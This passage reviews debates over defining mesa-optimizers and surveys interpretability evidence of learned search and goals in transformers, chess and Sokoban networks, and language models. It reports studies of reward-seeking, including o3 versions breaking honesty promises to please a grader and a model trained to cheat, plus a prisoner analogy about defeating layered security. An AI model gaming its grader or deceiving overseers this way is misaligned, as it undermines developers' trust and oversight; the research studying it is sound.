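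Barnett also argued that humans fail the definition, although they are supposed to be the standard example of mesa-optimizers. In Barnett's view, the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before it acts, so it relies mostly on heuristics. Barnett saw little reason to think that it scores even those few alternatives against an explicit objective. A commenter answered that the September 11 attackers must have searched through possible plans. Barnett replied that walking around, looking for food and working at a job are more typical human actions.

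Part of this dispute concerns the word "explicit". The same commenter suggested that an objective might be encoded in the connections of a neural network. Barnett would not call such an objective explicit unless someone could easily extract it, and predicted that extracting any coherent reward function from a human brain would be very difficult. On this reading, whether a system has an explicit objective depends partly on how good the extraction tools are, which is awkward for a definition that is supposed to describe what the system physically does.

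Mikulik accepted much of the criticism. He separated two claims that the 2019 paper had conflated. The first, which he labeled "Optimisers", is that optimization is a good description of how agents work. The second, "Mesa≠Base", is that a trained system's own goals generally differ from the reward, however those goals ought to be described. Mikulik was happy to drop the first claim but wanted to keep the second, because it identifies a possible source of malign generalization and humans are not a counterexample to it. He admitted that he usually said "mesa-optimiser" without implying search, though strictly this was "sinful".

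Shah made the same point with three levels of generality. In the most general case, a trained system generalizes in some arbitrary bad way. In the most specific, it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function. In the middle case, it makes sense to call the system goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective. Shah thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the most specific case, and wanted them to test their solutions against the middle one.

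This leaves open what makes a system goal-directed, if not search. Barnett's answer was the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating something as if it had goals because that is the best available way to predict it. Mikulik thought there was more to goals than that, since neuroscientists can study the processes behind them and people experience their own goals directly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) examines behavioral and mechanistic definitions and concludes that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model of an agent fits the system. If so, Shah's middle level has no sharper boundary than "search" does.

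Another commenter defended the importance of search with a story about three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads, works and socializes, though she would walk out if she found a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day but spends a total of one hour watching the guards, exploring the grounds and thinking hard about how to get out. The prison should treat Bob like Alice, even though his psychology is like Carol's. If the prison has five layers of security and each is 90% reliable, all five fail by chance only once in 100,000 times. That is enough to keep Carol inside with 99.999% certainty, but not Bob, because he will arrange for all five to fail together.

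The story is a good answer to the point about human habits. A system can rely on heuristics for 96% of its day and still be dangerous because of the planning it does in the rest. The story doesn't address the keys example, which involves no planning. Another commenter pointed out that the story also creates a difficulty for proposed solutions. Under the strict definition, researchers might try to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check it, but the commenter doubted that this would work on a system like Bob. A little search may make a system dangerous without making its objective easy to find.

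### Optimization as a physical process

Alex Flint avoids the question of what happens inside an optimizer by defining a larger physical system. In *The ground of optimization*, an optimizing system tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, even after something disturbs it. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a tree, which keeps growing after losing a branch. The water in a capped bottle does not, because a molecule that gets out has no tendency to return.

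The essay's first example is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess of x = 1 and repeatedly takes a small step down the slope of (x² − 2)². With a step size of 0.001, the second guess is 1.004. If someone changes the stored guess to 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and later steps bring it back toward 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after this kind of interference. A first guess of −1 leads to the negative root, so Flint isn't quite right that the first guess can be any number. The program still fits the definition, but its basin is smaller than he claims.

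Solvers that do not iterate are a harder case. For the curve −x² + 6x, a program using the formula −b/2a finds the peak at x = 3. If someone changes the stored 6 to an 8 during the calculation, the program returns 4, and no later step corrects it. It solves the same kind of problem as the square-root program but is not robust in the same way. Even a brute-force search can fail the test. It often stores the best score found so far, and if someone replaces that score with an impossibly high one, no later candidate can beat it. Flint's definition therefore excludes some of the clearest examples of an optimizer_1.

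It also changes what one can ask about a trained network. Flint warns that "is X an optimizer?" may have no answer when X is only part of an optimizing system. A person trying to get rich needs a liver, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is optimizing for money. Similarly, the key-collecting agent has to be examined together with its maze. One of Flint's measures, retargetability, recovers some of what the 2019 definition was meant to capture. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, while no microscopic change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. A highly retargetable system has something like a stored goal, whether or not it searches.

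A later review of the essay objected that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent steer many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without a learning condition, the reviewer argued, the class of dangerous optimizing systems also includes bacteria and runaway global warming, which require very different solutions from AI. The objection is persuasive if the aim is to define AI risk, although Flint treats goal-directed agents as a narrower class of optimizing systems.

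### Five systems compared

The table applies these definitions to five systems. The column for the 2019 definition shows only whether a system is an optimizer; to be a mesa-optimizer, it must also be the product of another optimizer, such as training or evolution. Some entries extend the definitions to cases their authors did not discuss. Malign generalization has no column because it is an outcome that could occur in any trained system.

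| System | Optimizer under the 2019 definition | Optimizer_2 | Selection or control | Optimizing system, together with its surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Neither | No |
| Linear program solver | Yes | No | Selection | Only if it recovers when someone changes its working values |
| Plant | No | Yes, in that it reliably grows toward certain states | Control | Yes |
| Key-collecting agent | No | Yes, within its maze | Control | Yes, if it still reaches keys after someone moves it |
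| Human | Disputed: Hubinger says probably, Barnett says no | Yes | Control, with some selection inside | Yes |

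## What has been found inside trained networks

In the toy model of Hubinger and colleagues, learned search becomes more likely as training tasks become more varied. If every bit of optimization that the learned algorithm contributes takes the same amount of optimization to find, training should devote either nothing or everything to that algorithm. If each further bit takes more than the last, the change is more gradual. Let P, the optimization available in training, be 100 bits, and let f(x), the amount needed to find an algorithm that contributes x bits per run, be x². The total optimization for each of the N versions of the task, (P − f(x)) / N + x, then peaks at x = N/2, so the best x is 1 for 2 versions, 5 for 10 and 10 for 20. At 20 versions, finding the algorithm uses all 100 bits, so x can rise no further. On these numbers, a network trained on moderately varied tasks would do some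 optimization of its own and otherwise rely on behavior that training had fixed in advance.

The model accounts for the optimization needed to find a search procedure during training but, apart from a footnote that caps x, leaves out the computation the network needs to run it. A network usually does a fixed amount of computation for each output, so evaluating more candidates leaves less for everything else, and good heuristics may be a better use of it. Search appeals to human programmers partly because it takes few lines to write. That advantage doesn't apply to gradient descent, which looks for parameters that score well within a given amount of computation. The objection is weakest for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes, where no rule of thumb can replace trying out routes.

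A related distinction is between direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer solves each new problem by optimizing. An amortized optimizer has learned from many earlier problems which answers tend to be good, and it applies that knowledge without optimizing again. For example, a driver who compares routes before every trip is optimizing directly, while an experienced taxi driver may already know where to turn. What the 2019 paper calls a mesa-optimizer is roughly a direct optimizer produced by training. An amortized optimizer might steer its surroundings just as well, which would make it an optimizer_2 that does not search.

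A network that contains a plan might have produced it by recognizing a familiar pattern. To show that the network optimizes directly, investigators need evidence that it generates several candidates and compares them. The 2019 definition also requires the network to compare them by an objective represented inside it, which is even harder to show.

### Networks that fit a model to their input

The clearest case of learned optimization involves no planning. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most large language models, to predict the next item in sequences from simulated physical systems. Each sequence has its own rule for generating each item from the last, so the network has to infer that rule from the items it has already seen.

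Their hypothesis was that the network does this by running gradient descent on the sequence. In the simplest case, each item is a number and the rule is to multiply by some Φ. The objective is then

L(Φ) = ½ Σ (next item − Φ × current item)²

summed over the pairs seen so far. Suppose the input is 1, 2, 4, 8. Starting from Φ = 0 with a step size of 0.04, one step of gradient descent gives Φ = 1.68, which predicts 13.4 as the next number. A second step gives 1.95 and predicts 15.6, close to the correct answer of 16. The network's own parameters stay the same throughout, because Φ exists only in its temporary activity.

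Von Oswald and colleagues proved that a single layer of simplified attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer, can carry out one such step. They then trained single-layer networks and found that the weights implemented this step almost exactly. The evidence for full transformers is less direct. Networks with three and seven layers predicted about as accurately as three and seven steps, respectively, of a more elaborate version of the algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy and not for resemblance to the networks. They also trained linear probes, simple models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted the next item more accurately from deeper layers, as one would expect if each layer improved the estimate. The match in the single-layer weights is stronger evidence than equal accuracy, which could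 in principle come from a different algorithm.

These networks are optimizers in the first sense, if gradient descent counts as search. Their objective differs little from the training objective, since both measure prediction error. Nothing in the experiment suggests that they steer anything. The single-layer network is a borderline case of search, because taking one step from a fixed starting point amounts to applying a formula.

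Von Oswald and colleagues also designed a "mesa-layer" that finds the best Φ exactly instead of approaching it step by step. A network with one ordinary attention layer and one mesa-layer predicted better than any other they tried. *MesaNet* (2025) develops this idea further, and its models score close to several rival designs on a range of benchmarks. But engineers built this optimizer into the network, as TreeQN's designers did with its tree search, so its success shows that optimization inside a network can be useful but doesn't show that training tends to produce it.

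### Look-ahead in chess

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues guessed that a network trained by Q-learning to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search. The best-studied chess network is Leela Chess Zero, which normally works with an external program that searches possible continuations. The network learns to predict how often that program would visit each move, so its task is to amortize a search. The question is whether the network also learned to look ahead by itself.

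Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the external search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker version does not. For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered position and copied the network's activity on one square of that position into its processing of the original. The most revealing square was where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Corrupting it reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Even the most influential square with no obvious connection to the first move or the alteration would, on average, lower it only to about 37%. A probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy.

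The network therefore represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. That is a plan, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares it with other plans. Cruz's *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) comes closer to showing search. Cruz found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and presents evidence that it considers several lines of play, although this varies greatly with the position.

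A look-ahead mechanism can work without determining what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers did nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which some intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism still operated in these puzzles. In 87% of them the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues counteracted its bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

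The network also has a separate output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97% of the failed puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. Someone who found both the look-ahead and the evaluation, and concluded that the network plays the move they favor together, would have predicted the wrong move. This weakens the 2019 paper's main reason for defining optimizers by their structure, which was that structure helps predict behavior. To predict behavior, an investigator also has to know how much the search influences the output.

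### A search found in the weights

Better evidence comes from experiments with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can make a level unsolvable by pushing a box into a corner. The agents learned by reinforcement and had no built-in model of the game to plan with. Their networks are recurrent, so they keep information from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues had listed this property as one that favors learned optimization. The levels also vary enough to make simple heuristics unreliable.

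Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes to read, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and that changed when a route turned out to be blocked. The agent's plans became more accurate when the researchers made it wait five steps before acting.

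To test whether the plans controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. Making this change in the final layer caused the agent to walk the long way in 98.8% of cases and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% of the walking cases and 4.1% of the box-pushing cases.

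In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) then traced how a network of the same type constructs its plans. They found 59 channels, each a grid of values laid over the board, that store future movements. Erasing the memory in these channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they erased it in 37 other channels. Certain groups of weights extend a path one square at a time. When a path hits an obstacle, a negative signal travels back along it and removes the last few steps, so that an alternative can replace it. If two paths remain, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one is left. The researchers used this understanding to make an agent trained on ten-by-ten boards solve a forty-by-forty level, by strengthening the weights that extend paths.

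The Sokoban network produces candidate plans, rejects bad ones and selects among the rest, and the result determines what the agent does. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, and contrast theirs with the networks of von Oswald and colleagues, which optimize but do not behave as agents. In Skalse's terms, the Sokoban agent is an optimizer_1 and, within its puzzles, also an optimizer_2.

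The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the strength of a path's activity as a learned estimate of its value. Training subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every step, but the activity does not reflect the length of a path. The agent still tends to take short paths, because they are usually the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers consider this mismatch between the learned values and the reward harmless. But Hubinger said of the badly labeled maze program that the objective is whatever the search selects for. On that view, the preference for short paths is part of the objective even though the network stores no score for length, so the mismatch is smaller than it first appears. An investigator could then read every value in the path channels and still miss part of what the agent is optimizing for.

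### Planning a rhyme

Large language models are harder to examine than game-playing networks, so there is less evidence about their planning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, used the approximation to form hypotheses, and tested these by intervening on the original model.

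In one experiment, the model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". It ended the second line with "rabbit". Before it began that line, internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led to another ending. In 25 other poems, they added features for a word of their choice, and the model ended the line with that word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because the method misses some or because the model does not always plan.

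The model clearly chose some of its words to prepare for a later one. It also had two possible endings available at once, which resembles the first stage of a search. But a learned association with the sound of "grab it" could have activated both endings, and the experiment did not identify a procedure that scored them against an objective. The model was planning its own text, which is no evidence that it steers anything outside that text. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) has since proposed much simpler measures of this kind of planning and applied them to rhymes and question answering. These measures make it easier to check how common planning is, but detecting that a model prepared for a later word would not by itself reveal how it chose that word.

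### Goals without a located search

Other experiments test for a goal without determining how the system pursues it. In a well-known example from 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a reinforcement learning agent that learned to run to the right through a level instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. Such an agent can look pseudo-aligned whether or not it performs a search internally.

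In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied a more demanding test to language models. They wanted to know whether a model does what its users or developers want, or what it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The two motives produce the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

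To separate them, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents had to describe both parties because, in earlier trials that described only one, models inferred that the other wanted the same thing, so a change in behavior did not reveal whom they were trying to please. The researchers also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it identified the correct party.

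They then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards task completion, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an earlier version were 40% and 24%. In a separate test of coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with an existing version trained to cheat for reward. The unmodified model shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version trained to cheat shifted by 86.

 

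The o3 result goes beyond observation because changing the model's belief about the grader redirected its behavior. In Flint's terms, the late version is retargetable, which suggests something like a stored goal. The experiment does not locate that goal or show that the model compares plans. Nor does it show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other objective, as in deceptive alignment.

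If the base objective is the grader's score, a model that values the score for its own sake has arguably learned the base objective. The failure would then be one of outer alignment, because the score doesn't match what the developers wanted.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's research on the internals of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found, using probes, that the model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This connects the behavior to an internal representation, but a representation of the grader is not a search or an objective.

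### Search in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A model may list three plans, find problems with two and carry out the third, which is search in the ordinary sense. Whether the search is internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Each pass through the network produces only a word or part of a word, and no single pass has to compare whole plans. But the network reads what it has already written, so the text serves as its memory. Hubinger and colleagues allow a recurrent network to spread its optimization over many steps by storing intermediate results, so it seems arbitrary to exclude a language model because it stores them in English.

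The origin of the search also matters. If a developer's program samples a hundred answers and keeps the one that a separate scorer rates highest, the developer designed the search, as with Leela's external program. If the model learned to propose and reject plans through reinforcement learning, training produced the search, and the model together with its text is a good candidate for a mesa-optimizer.

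The objective is harder to classify. When a user asks for the cheapest flight, the objective comes from the request, not from training. Training produced whatever leads the model to adopt that objective. This could be concern for the user or an expectation about how a grader will score the result.

Written reasoning can also misdescribe the computation behind it. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. A network that writes out a comparison of three plans might likewise have chosen among them in some other way.

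Agents that use tools move part of the search outside the model. A coding agent might run five versions of a program in an isolated test environment and keep the fastest. In Demski's terms this is selection, with the computer evaluating the candidates. If the agent instead experiments on a company's live database, each attempt changes what it can do next, and the process is closer to control. Either agent could reliably produce a particular result without comparing plans inside its network, and someone who examined only the weights might not find the candidates or the score used to choose between them.
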